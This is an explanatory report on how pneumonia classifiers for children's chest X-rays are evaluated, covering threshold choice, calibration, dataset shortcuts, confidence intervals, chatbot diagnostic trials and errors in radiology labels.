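The validation threshold is the one that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation images. Using it instead of 0.5 improved balanced accuracy for every network. The average change, including a small network trained from scratch, was 0.090. Two papers could therefore report quite different scores for the same trained network if one used 0.5 and the other tuned the threshold.

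Even with the tuned thresholds, specificity was only 55.7% to 67.1%, so the networks wrongly flagged 33% to 44% of normal X-rays. They missed under 4% of pneumonia cases, with sensitivities of 96.3% to 99.6%. A hospital that used such a classifier to decide which children to treat would treat many healthy children.

The high AUROCs indicate that the networks usually ranked pneumonia images above normal ones. Much of the error came from where the threshold fell. When the researchers used the test labels to choose a threshold for each network, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.870. The higher figure is not a valid test score because it depends on those labels, but the increase shows that the thresholds chosen on validation images fit the test images poorly. Normal test images probably received higher pneumonia scores than normal validation images did.

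A less direct use of the test data recovered most of the loss. The researchers assumed a prevalence for the test images and set the threshold so that the share of images called pneumonia matched it. This raised balanced accuracy to 0.863, achieving 92% of the possible gain. The method needs no labels for individual images, but it needs a good estimate of prevalence. That is easy to get for a public test set with a known class mix, but in a clinic, prevalence is often uncertain and may change with the season. Vangala and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general rule.

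### Calibration that barely transfers

The networks' probabilities were also unreliable on the official test split. Vangala and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error averaged 0.172, which means that confidence typically differed from the share of correct answers by about 17 percentage points.

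The researchers tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident, but the ranking of the images stays the same. They chose the temperature that best fitted the validation images and applied it to the test images.

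The average error fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it rose in 9 of 26 training runs. The error fell from 0.248 to 0.191 for EfficientNet-B0 but rose from 0.119 to 0.143 for ResNet-18. The average temperature was 1.41, but it was below 1 in nine runs, which made those networks more confident rather than less.

The calibration component of the Brier score also worsened slightly after temperature scaling, from 0.0655 to 0.0705. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Temperature scaling often works when the validation and test images are alike, so these results are not evidence against the method in general. They show that a claim that a pneumonia classifier "was calibrated" is of little use unless it specifies which images the researchers used to check.

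### Does the choice of network matter?

Vangala and colleagues write in their abstract that the eight pretrained networks differ by only 0.026 in AUROC, but in their results table the fine-tuned networks range from 0.893 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.974 for ViT-B/16, a difference of 0.081. They do not explain the smaller figure. The six best networks lie within 0.028 of one another, so 0.026 might describe a subset of the networks or an earlier set of runs, but this is a guess.

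The error matters because the researchers use 0.026 to argue that fine-tuning a network instead of freezing it matters more than the choice of network. Fine-tuning changed AUROC by 0.044 on average and by up to 0.103, but only the largest change, for EfficientNet-B0, exceeds the correct range of 0.081.

A range is also a poor comparison for an average, because it reflects only the best and worst networks. The average difference between any two of the eight fine-tuned networks, calculated from the table, is 0.034. By that measure, the decision to freeze or fine-tune mattered slightly more than the choice of network, but not by enough to support a strong claim. Fine-tuning did change the ranking, with DenseNet-121 falling from the second-highest AUROC to the sixth-highest.

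The claim about thresholds is better supported, although the original comparison mixes two measures by setting a 0.090 change in balanced accuracy against a 0.026 difference in AUROC. In balanced accuracy, the best and worst pretrained networks differ by 0.060 at the validation thresholds and by 0.100 at a threshold of 0.5. Changing the threshold therefore had about as large an effect as replacing the worst of these networks with the best.

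Vangala and colleagues also warn against ranking the pretrained networks, because each AUROC has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.02. The warning makes sense for the six best networks but not for the whole group, because ViT-B/16 outscored ResNet-18 by 0.065 and EfficientNet-B0 by 0.081, differences too large for their intervals to overlap.

The file-only test, the partition test and the calibration results do not use the 0.026 figure. An error in a headline number still justifies some caution about the rest of the paper until another group repeats the work. The file-only test would be a good one to repeat first, since it needs only the public files and very little computing.

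### Whether image classifiers use the shortcut

The audit shows that the training image files contained a shortcut, but Vangala and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that any image classifier used it. An image network receives decoded pixels at a fixed size, so the original width, file size and quantisation tables never reach it, as the same four researchers explain in a later audit of brain scans, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026). A network could still learn from traces that the processing leaves in the pixels, such as resizing artefacts, overall brightness or the way the image frames the body.

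Some results fit this explanation. Classifiers tested on X-rays from the original training part have scored almost perfectly, and classifiers tested on the official split have mostly failed on normal images, the class that differs most between the two parts. But a network that relied entirely on the lungs might also do poorly on the normal test images if, for example, they came from children of a different age or from another machine.

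Vangala and colleagues also used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each pixel contributed to one network's answers. On average, 34.5% of the contribution came from outside the body when the network answered "pneumonia", and 17.0% when it answered "normal". These shares seem high for a diagnosis that depends on the lungs, but dark parts of the lungs may have been counted as outside the body, because the researchers outlined the body automatically as the largest connected bright area. They treat the figures as a description and do not claim that the network used a shortcut.

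Every image in PneumoniaMNIST has the same size and format, so the original file properties are gone, but traces of them may remain. The MedMNIST team's square crop removed more from elongated X-rays than from nearly square ones. An X-ray of 2,000 × 1,700 pixels would lose 15% of its area, and one of 1,200 × 700 pixels would lose 42%. If the shapes differ between the classes, the chest will tend to fill more of the frame in one class than in the other, and this difference could remain visible at 28 × 28 pixels. Images that were compressed or shrunk by different amounts could also differ in texture.

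Nobody seems to have published a test of how much of the shortcut survives in PneumoniaMNIST. If it does survive, it probably inflates validation scores more than test scores, because the validation images come from the original training set, where the file rule works, while the test images come from the official test set, where it fails. Researchers who chose between networks by their validation scores might then favour those that relied most on the shortcut.

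In the closest experiment, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network can classify medical images using only patterns that people cannot interpret. They first trained a network in the ordinary way on 32 × 32 pixel images from PneumoniaMNIST. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they then picked a class at random and altered the pixels until the network predicted that class. They changed no pixel by more than 4 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

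They labelled each altered image with the randomly chosen class and trained a new network on these images. A radiologist would have seen no change in the images and would have thought many of the labels were wrong. The only consistent link between image and label was the faint pattern that had influenced the first network. The new network still had a balanced accuracy of 81.6% on the unaltered official test images.

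This shows that PneumoniaMNIST contains useful patterns that people cannot see. The file-only shortcut is unlikely to fully explain them, because they worked on the official test split, where the file-only model scored no better than chance. Mouton and colleagues did not identify the patterns, which could come from the texture of diseased lungs or from some part of the processing shared by the training and test images. The new network also did well on test images damaged by blur, noise and similar problems. On the other four datasets in the experiment, networks trained this way mostly scored only slightly above chance on damaged images.

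### Similar audits of brain scans and mammograms

In the brain-scan audit, from October 2026, Vangala and colleagues found a file shortcut that does carry over to the test images. They examined a widely used collection of MRI scans sorted into three types of tumour and "no tumour". Using file properties alone, a gradient-boosted tree separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test split, compared with 0.989 for the best image network. The collection combines several sources, and the scans without tumours came from a different source than the others, so a file's origin largely revealed its label.

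The official split of this collection also had near-copies of 460 of its 1,600 test images in the training set. When the auditors removed those 460 images from the test set, average balanced accuracy on the four classes rose by 0.009, so the duplicates had not inflated the score. Removing them did not change the difference between sources. The Kermany collection, by contrast, has no detected copies across its official split, and its file shortcut fails on the test images.

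In November 2026, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi tested six collections of mammograms in *Label leakage through file headers*. They decided that if non-medical information gave an AUROC of 0.60 or more, work on that collection should stop until someone had investigated it. In a collection from King Abdulaziz University, image dimensions alone separated suspicious from negative mammograms with an AUROC of 1.00 in the team's own copy and 0.979 in a public one.

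The team then resized the public images to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks. Four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUROC of 0.847. Resizing had made the dimensions the same but left the accompanying difference in texture. It may have had a similar effect on the Kermany X-rays, but the mammogram results cannot show whether it did.

The other collections had smaller problems or none that the tests could detect. In a Chinese collection, the part of the database that a patient came from predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.775. One part of that database, tested separately, passed the planned tests but failed one that Toufah and colleagues added later, in which the patient's serial number alone gave an AUROC of 0.993. An image network is not given serial numbers, but the result shows that passing a few file tests does not prove that a collection is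 sound.

A third collection, CBIS-DDSM, failed with an average AUROC of 0.654 from image dimensions, although the team chose to judge it by that average only after seeing the results. On the official splits for its two types of abnormality, the scores were below 0.60. INbreast and an incomplete copy of VinDr-Mammo passed the one test the team ran on them, and a collection of simulated mammograms passed two. The team had also planned to test BreastMNIST, the breast ultrasound dataset in the MedMNIST family, but did not.

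## What 624 or 44 test images can show

A test set is a sample, so a classifier would have scored slightly differently on X-rays of 624 other children from the same hospital, even without a shortcut or a shift between the training and test images. On the official test split, this sampling error is a few percentage points, which is more than many of the improvements that papers report. It was much larger in a 2025 trial that tested chatbots on 44 of the Kermany X-rays, and the researchers also compared the result with the wrong figure for random guessing.

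### The margin around one score

A confidence interval expresses the sampling error in a score. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a formula in 1927 that suits accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, because each is a share of correct answers. If a classifier is right on a share p of n images, the two ends of the 95% Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

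The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same result for large test sets but fails for small ones and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a network got all 16 images in the Kaggle validation set right, the simpler formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly leaves no room for error. The Wilson interval would run from 81% to 100%.

| Score | Correct answers | 95% Wilson interval |
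|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the official test split | 530 of 624 (85%) | 82% to 88% |
| Sensitivity on the official test split | 388 of 390 (99.5%) | 98.2% to 99.9% |
| Specificity on the official test split | 147 of 234 (63%) | 56% to 69% |
| Accuracy on the Kaggle validation set | 16 of 16 (100%) | 81% to 100% |
| Sensitivity with eight pneumonia cases | 4 of 8 (50%) | 22% to 78% |

An accuracy of 85% on the official 624-image test split has a margin of about ±3 points. A specificity of 63%, close to what Vangala and colleagues found for their best network, has a margin of about ±6 points because only 234 of the images are normal. The true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 44%. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of images, so halving one takes four times as many. The margin for sensitivity depends on the number of pneumonia images, which can be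 small even in a large collection, as in CheXpert's test set.

There are several other ways to calculate an interval. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the common ones on 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. They had results from 19 trained models on each task. For each of the 456 combinations of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, calculated an interval from each and counted how often the interval contained the true score, which a 95% interval should do about 95% of the time.

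For accuracy on ten images, the Wilson interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Two versions of the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing images from the test set, did so only 91% and 88% of the time. Above about 25 images, the choice of method hardly mattered. Even a reliable interval can be too wide to be useful, and with ten images the typical width was about 50 percentage points. Narrowing it to 10 points took about 250 images. For balanced accuracy, a width of 5 points required about 1,000 images, more than the official test split contains.

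André and colleagues warn that these methods assume independent images, and that including several images of one patient will generally make the interval too narrow. This may happen with the Kermany X-rays. In the most extreme case, every child in the test set would have two X-rays and the classifier would always be right on both or wrong on both. The 624 images would then give only as much information as 312 independent ones, and the margin around an accuracy of 85% would grow from ±2.8 to ±4 percentage points.

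An interval calculated from one hospital's images also doesn't account for how performance may change at another hospital. In Rafferty and Rajan's external test, the change of hospital sharply lowered specificity.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose we test two models on the official test split. Both classify 502 images correctly and 54 incorrectly. Only the first is correct on another 40, and only the second on the remaining 28. Their accuracies are 86.9% and 84.9%, a difference of 12 images.

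The overlap between the two scores' Wilson intervals does not settle whether the first model is better. Both models were tested on the same easy and hard images, so a paired comparison is more informative. The 556 images on which they were both right or both wrong provide no evidence about which is better. The comparison therefore depends on whether a split of 40 to 28 on the other 68 could easily arise if the models were equally good.

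McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, divides the squared difference by the number of disagreements, which gives (40 − 28)² / (40 + 28) = 2.1. The p-value is about 0.15 (0.18 by an exact calculation), so two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if the p-value is below 0.05.

The same difference of 12 images would be stronger evidence if the models disagreed less often. If one model got 16 images right that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened for 4 images, the p-value would be about 0.01. Accuracy scores alone don't give these two counts, so readers who want to run the test need the models' answers for each image, or at least the counts themselves.

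Two models' accuracy scores on the same test images show how many more images one model got right. By McNemar's test, a lead of k images is significant at the 0.05 level only if the models disagree on fewer than about k²/3.84 images, which is 37 for a lead of 12. In the 2021 baselines for PneumoniaMNIST, ResNet-50 got about 19 more images right with enlarged inputs, a lead that is significant only if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 94 images. The published results do not include the number of disagreements, so it is unclear whether the improvement was real.

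Google AutoML Vision led the next best set-up by about 38 images, and the limit for a lead of that size is 376 disagreements. The two made only about 106 errors in total, so they disagreed on at most about 106 images. Sampling error is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the lead.

These calculations assume that the researchers did not use the test images to choose which model to report. If they tried 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 85% and errors unrelated to those of the others, the best would score about 87.7% on 624 images by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. But many groups have tested models on these images over the years, and the highest published scores are probably partly due to this kind of luck.

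### How often papers claim a lead they cannot support

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a significance test. Among classification papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images. The median difference in accuracy between the top two methods was one percentage point, or five images in a test set of that size.

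The researchers then estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers gave enough information for this estimate. The probability was above 5% in 86% of those classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. The corresponding shares of segmentation papers were 53% and 25%.

A probability above 5% means only that the evidence fell short of a conventional standard, and many of the methods behind that 86% of claims may well have been better.

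The estimates also depend on how often both methods were right on the same image, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed that both were right on 67% of the test images, the median from their own experiments with five networks on 12 tasks. But if two methods are each 90% accurate, both must be right on at least 80% of the images. In such cases the researchers used the nearest possible value, here 80%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real classifiers usually do fail on some of the same images, so this assumption probably makes the claims look less well supported than they are.

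For the invented pair of models, the formula gives a 7% probability that the second model is at least as good with the actual counts of 40 and 28, but 18% with the researchers' assumption. The researchers repeated their analysis with 47% and 83% in place of 67% and reached the same overall conclusion, so the finding that many claims lack support is more reliable than the exact percentages.

By their calculations, confirming an improvement of one percentage point takes at least about 4,000 images, which is eight times the median test set and more than six times the official test split. A paper that reports a one-point gain on PneumoniaMNIST has therefore probably not shown that its method is better, unless the two models disagree on very few images.

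An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found that only one of 221 segmentation papers gave a confidence interval. The group could reconstruct intervals for 77 papers, and the median interval was three times as wide as the median difference between the top two methods. That comparison ignores the fact that both methods were tested on the same cases, so the 2025 analysis is a better guide to whether one method beat another.

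### Four chatbots and 44 X-rays

Small test sets can also lead researchers to conclude too much from a poor score. In *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, Gillette, Lu and Heston (2025) tested ChatGPT o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in May and June 2025. Of the 44 images they drew at random from the Kermany collection, 17 showed bacterial pneumonia, 13 viral pneumonia and 14 no abnormality. Each chatbot read each image twice, giving 352 readings.

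Gillette and colleagues told the chatbots that the image was the X-ray of a child "with suspected pneumonia" and asked, "is the pneumonia bacterial or viral?" before asking whether the X-ray was normal. They required a one-word answer. This wording presents pneumonia as the expected finding, which may have made the chatbots less likely to answer "normal". The prompt was the same throughout, so the trial cannot show how much the wording affected the answers.

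The researchers had planned to use 122 images, the number they needed to test consistency between readings. They had also planned to stop early if accuracy was within 5% of chance and had little prospect of exceeding 50%. They stopped after 44 images because they judged that the results met both conditions.

The main measure was strict accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if both of a chatbot's readings match the reference label. The average was 31%, which the paper describes as chance level because a random guess among three answers is right 33% of the time. The counts and the last column in the table were calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

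| Chatbot | Images right twice, of 44 | Strict accuracy | Published interval | Wilson interval for 44 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 10 | 23% | 15% to 33% | 13% to 37% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 12 | 27% | 19% to 37% | 16% to 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 30% | 21% to 40% | 18% to 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 45% | 35% to 55% | 32% to 60% |

The published intervals should be wider. They match a sample of 88, the number of readings per chatbot, but strict accuracy combines two readings into one result, so each chatbot has only 44 results. The differences between the chatbots were not statistically significant (p = 0.093), so the trial does not establish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the four.

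Strict accuracy was 54% for viral pneumonia, 27% for bacterial pneumonia and 16% for normal images (18% in the abstract). Telling viral from bacterial pneumonia on an X-ray is also hard for doctors. Gillette and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four radiologists correctly identified 81% to 95% of normal X-rays and 49% to 71% of bacterial cases, but only 15% to 21% of viral cases. The chatbots may have scored higher on viral pneumonia only because they often answered "viral".

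Confusing the two types of pneumonia counts as an error in this trial but not in PneumoniaMNIST. The results do not include a separate score for telling pneumonia from normal, so they cannot be compared with the accuracies on the official test split.

### Recalculating the level of chance

The 33% baseline is correct for a single reading, but strict accuracy requires two right answers. A chatbot that guessed at random and independently each time would be right twice on about 11% of the images (1/3 × 1/3).

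The chatbots gave the same answer both times in 60% of cases, so their two readings were not independent. A guesser with the same repeat rate would be right both times on 20% of the images (60% × 1/3). It would reach 33% only if it always repeated its first answer.

A strict accuracy of 31% is better than the 11% or 20% expected from guessing. The published consistency figure implies that the chatbots repeated their answer in 106 of the 176 pairs of readings. The repeated answer was right in 55 of those 106 pairs, or 52%, whereas a repeated guess would be right about a third of the time.

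The evidence for the group as a whole is still weak, because all four chatbots read the same 44 images and may have found the same ones hard. If we count only 44 independent results, the interval around 31% runs from 20% to 46%, so its lower end is at the higher of the two baselines. The case is clearer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interval starts at 32%. A guesser that repeated itself 71% of the time, as the most consistent chatbot in the trial did, would have a strict accuracy of 24%. The intervals of the other three chatbots all include 20%.

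The paper is unclear about what some of its percentages count. Gillette and colleagues define accuracy as two matching readings, and their intervals for the three classes and for the overall result fit that definition. But their intervals for individual chatbots and their test comparing viral with normal images fit a count of single readings. If 31% is the share of single readings that were right, then 33% is the correct baseline and the chatbots performed at about chance. The chatbots' individual answers would show which count the paper used.

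By the paper's own definition, though, the results do not support the claim in its title. They also did not meet the rule for stopping early, because an accuracy of 31% is more than 5 points above a baseline of 11% or 20%. The trial should therefore have continued beyond 44 images.

The chatbots changed their answer to the same image and prompt 40% of the time, a result that does not depend on the baseline. This inconsistency is a serious weakness in a diagnostic tool, whatever its average accuracy.

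The chatbots also did poorly on normal images. The published interval of 8% to 28% treats the four chatbots' results as independent. Counting only the 14 different images gives a wider interval of 5% to 42%, still far below the radiologists' 81% to 95%. The trial is therefore good evidence against relying on these chatbots with this prompt, though it does not show that they were guessing.

The University of Washington's press release on the trial, *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray*, calls the result "a 50-50 toss-up" and quotes Heston comparing it to a coin flip. Both comparisons are wrong because there were three possible answers, not two.

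### Larger trials on the same collection

A larger 2025 trial suggests that false alarms were the main problem for several chatbots. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Binary Classification of Pediatric Chest X-Rays* used 500 normal images and 500 images of bacterial pneumonia from the Guangzhou hospital. Five models received the same prompts, with two possible answers. The last column is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

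| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 82% | 56% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 97% | 25% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 18% | 0.59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

With 500 normal images, the margin around each specificity is at most about ±4 points, so sampling error cannot explain most of these differences. Claude 4 Sonnet classified every image as pneumonia, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score in the 44-image trial. The two trials used different prompts and answer options, so the contrast does not show that the newer model was worse at reading X-rays.

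Changing the prompt can affect accuracy by more than the sampling error, and a confidence interval for one prompt does not cover this effect. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance in Classifying Pneumonia from Chest X-Ray Images* tested GPT-4o with four prompts on 400 images from the official test split, half of them normal. Accuracy was 64.5% when the prompt asked only for a label and a confidence value, and 74% when it also asked for a short list of visible features, a 38-image difference too large to be sampling error. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well gave 70.75%, but the 13-image difference from the best prompt could be chance.

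The order of the answer options can also affect how many images a model gets right. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, on 100 X-rays from CheXpert, half of them with pneumonia. It got 56 right when "pneumonia" was the first option and 75 right when "no pneumonia" came first. The difference of 19 images is significant by McNemar's test, no matter how the errors under the two orders overlapped. Gillette and colleagues listed "normal" last, and the trial might have had a different result with another order.

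In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite MedGemma's prompts in search of better ones. They selected the version that scored best on 100 training images and tested it on the whole official test split at each of the four MedMNIST+ image sizes.

At 128 × 128 pixels, the search raised the larger MedGemma model's accuracy from 75.1% to 83.8%. That is about 55 more images classified correctly, too many for sampling error to explain. At 224 × 224 pixels, accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.5%, or seven images. This smaller gain would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the model's answers under the two prompts differed on no more than about 12 images, and the paper does not report how many differed.

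Sviridov and colleagues give the higher score as 84.46% ± 0.14, but the ±0.14 reflects only variation across five runs of the same test. The Wilson margin, which accounts for the choice of test images, is ±2.8 points, about 20 times as large. A reader who mistook ±0.14 for a confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the seven-image improvement was certain.

With the starting prompt, the smaller MedGemma model had an accuracy of exactly 37.5% on 28 × 28 images, which is the share of normal images in the test split. The other score in the paper confirms that the model called every image normal. A better prompt raised its accuracy to 68%. The starting score therefore measured the model's response to one prompt and very little of its ability to read the images.

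*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) also used all 624 test images, this time to evaluate ways of adjusting a model's internal signals while it answers. The researchers chose the settings and thresholds on 200 training images, so the selection effect described above does not affect the test score.

The general chatbots in the 2025 trials are well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a test of the latest ones on the Kermany X-rays. A later model, ChatGPT-5, made the opposite kind of error with pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, a January 2026 test on children's X-rays, found that the model recognised most normal images but missed 30% to 50% of cases.

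## Who decided that an image shows pneumonia

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which images ended up in a test set, but not for errors in the reference labels. In the Kermany collection, physicians assigned the labels after looking at the images. Other collections contain hundreds of thousands of X-rays, too many for physicians to label individually, so their makers used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists who later checked such labels rejected many of the pneumonia labels. They also often disagreed with one another, so having a radiologist assign the labels instead only partly solves the problem.

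A classifier can be more accurate than its training labels, because random errors in the labels partly cancel out over many images. But a test cannot show this if the test labels contain the same errors.

### CheXNet and the claim to beat radiologists

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14 in 2017. It contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. Software searched the radiologists' reports for 14 findings, including pneumonia.

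Later that year, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a 121-layer convolutional network trained on these images detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. The researchers' university repeated the claim in Stanford Engineering's announcement, *Can an algorithm diagnose pneumonia better than a radiologist?*

For this comparison, the researchers used labels from four Stanford radiologists instead of the software's labels. The radiologists, who had 4 to 28 years of experience, independently read 420 of the X-rays without any information about the patients. In an early version of the paper, the researchers compared each radiologist with the majority of the other three, and the network with the majority of each possible group of three. The network had an AUROC of 0.788. At a suitable threshold, it could match or exceed the sensitivity and specificity of each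 radiologist.

The latest version uses the F1 score instead. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of "pneumonia" answers that are correct. It equals twice the number of images marked pneumonia in both the reader's answers and the reference labels, divided by the sum of the numbers marked pneumonia in each. If two radiologists each call 50 images pneumonia and agree on 20 of them, the F1 is 40/100, or 0.40. The network's average F1 was 0.435 and the radiologists' was 0.387, a difference that was statistically significant in a bootstrap test.

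As the paper describes the method, each radiologist's average F1 score also included a comparison with the network's answers, which would have raised the radiologists' average. F1 is the same whichever of two readers counts as correct, so the radiologists' scores against the network would equal its scores against them. Those scores would make up a quarter of the radiologists' average, which would fall to about 0.37 without them.

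The result therefore shows that the network's labels matched the radiologists' labels more closely than the radiologists' labels matched each other. It does not show that the network was better at detecting pneumonia, because nobody checked the labels against laboratory tests or the patients' later outcomes. A network could get this result by labelling images much as an average radiologist would, without any individual's quirks.

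Rajpurkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the test was harder for the radiologists than their usual work. The radiologists had no earlier images or patient history, and they saw only frontal views, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. In a later test, also on 420 images, the Stanford group found that a new version of the network significantly outperformed radiologists on only one of the 14 findings, partial collapse of the lung.

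### What radiologists found when they checked the labels

In December 2017, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner published examples of ChestX-ray14 images whose labels he considered wrong. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces one set of images labelled as partial lung collapse, in which he outlined wrong labels in red and doubtful ones in orange. For his 2019 paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, he looked through images from ChestX-ray14 and a collection of arm X-rays.

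He was mainly concerned with the labels' positive predictive value, the share of images with a given label that really show the finding. According to a news report on the paper, AuntMinnie's *Study*, he found these values were "typically quite low" in ChestX-ray14, even after allowing for differences between radiologists.

Oakden-Rayner also asked whether the pneumonia label refers to pneumonia visible on the X-ray or pneumonia that a doctor diagnosed, according to HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?*, an account of a radiologists' discussion of CheXNet. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough may write "pneumonia" about a faint shadow that would otherwise mean little. Reports can also leave out what is plainly visible. In intensive care, for example, a radiologist may describe a patient's tubes only as "stable".

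Wrong labels in training probably weakened CheXNet, but they could not have inflated its score on the 420 images, because radiologists had labelled those afresh. The criticisms matter more for another result in the same paper, an AUROC of 0.763 for pneumonia on a fifth of ChestX-ray14, because the reference labels there came from the software. Neither the NIH team nor the Stanford group seems to have published a direct reply.

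Rafferty and Rajan later checked two other large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, whose labels also come from software that reads reports. Two radiologists said whether they agreed with the labels on 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six categories. For pneumonia, the radiologists agreed with 45% and 40% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with 35% and 15% in CheXpert. Each figure is based on only 20 images, so the margins of error are wide. The 15%, for example, has a confidence interval of 5% to 36%.

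Many of the errors arose because the software misread the report. One report in MIMIC-CXR describes a patient with lymphoma and a fever whose doctors wanted to check for pneumonia. Its conclusion was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the software labelled the image as pneumonia. Across all six categories in CheXpert, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of them.

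If the radiologist who accepted 9 of 20 pneumonia labels in MIMIC-CXR was right every time, a perfect classifier would match only those 9, and its sensitivity would appear to be 45%. The external test described at the start, in which a network's specificity fell to 32% on MIMIC-CXR, used labels of this kind, so some of the network's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

The two radiologists were also a fallible standard. For about a fifth of the images in each collection, one accepted the label and the other rejected it. In most of these cases, the one who rejected it saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding.

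### Relabelling 30,000 images

In 2018 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a contest for programs that detect pneumonia, and radiologists relabelled part of ChestX-ray14 for it. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the relabelled dataset. The organisers chose 30,000 X-rays at random from three groups: 15,000 with the original label of pneumonia or something similar, 7,500 with the label "no findings", and 7,500 with neither. The images came from 12,274 patients, one of whom had 75 X-rays.

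The radiologists drew a box around each opacity, or pale area, that suggested pneumonia. This corrected many of the software's mistakes, because a radiologist who saw no such opacity would not draw a box, whatever the report mentioned.

Three radiologists read 4,527 of the images. Fewer radiologists read the other 85%, so those labels depend more on one person's judgement. When radiologists drew overlapping boxes, the organisers kept only the area the boxes shared. Shih and colleagues note that only a limited number of cases went to adjudication, in which conflicting readings are reviewed and settled.

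Keeping only the shared area made boxes in the test images about a third smaller on average than those in the training images. A program that learned box sizes from the training images would therefore tend to draw boxes too large in the test, even if it found every opacity.

An "opacity suggestive of pneumonia" is also not the same thing as pneumonia. The radiologists did not have the symptoms or test results that a doctor would use to rule out other causes of a pale area, and they could not mark pneumonia that the X-ray did not show. The 86.9% accuracy that Kundu and colleagues reported on the RSNA images therefore measures how often their method matched radiologists' judgements about opacities. Such a method could help direct a doctor's attention to an abnormal area, but its accuracy does not show how many patients with pneumonia it would find.

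### Eleven cases of pneumonia in 500 images

With more readings per image, researchers can measure how much a label depends on who gave it. Five radiologists independently labelled each of 500 CheXpert test images, and three others read the same images for comparison. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues used these readings in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (January 2026) to study how disagreement among radiologists affects scores.

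A majority of the five radiologists saw pneumonia in only 11 of the 500 images. The numbers of pneumonia images in the table are calculated from the published group sizes and percentages. The table also gives the average F1 score of the three other radiologists and the F1 score of Gemini 3 Preview, a vision-language model from Google.

| Agreement among the five | Images | Majority said pneumonia | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3 Preview's F1 |
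|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 24 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 4 of 5 | 82 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 5 of 5 | 394 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| All images | 500 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The radiologists voted three to two for pneumonia in eight of the 11 cases and were unanimous in only two. If one radiologist in the majority had voted differently on each of those eight, only three cases would remain. The vote was three to two against pneumonia on another 16 images, and one changed vote in the majority on each would have raised the total from 11 to 27.

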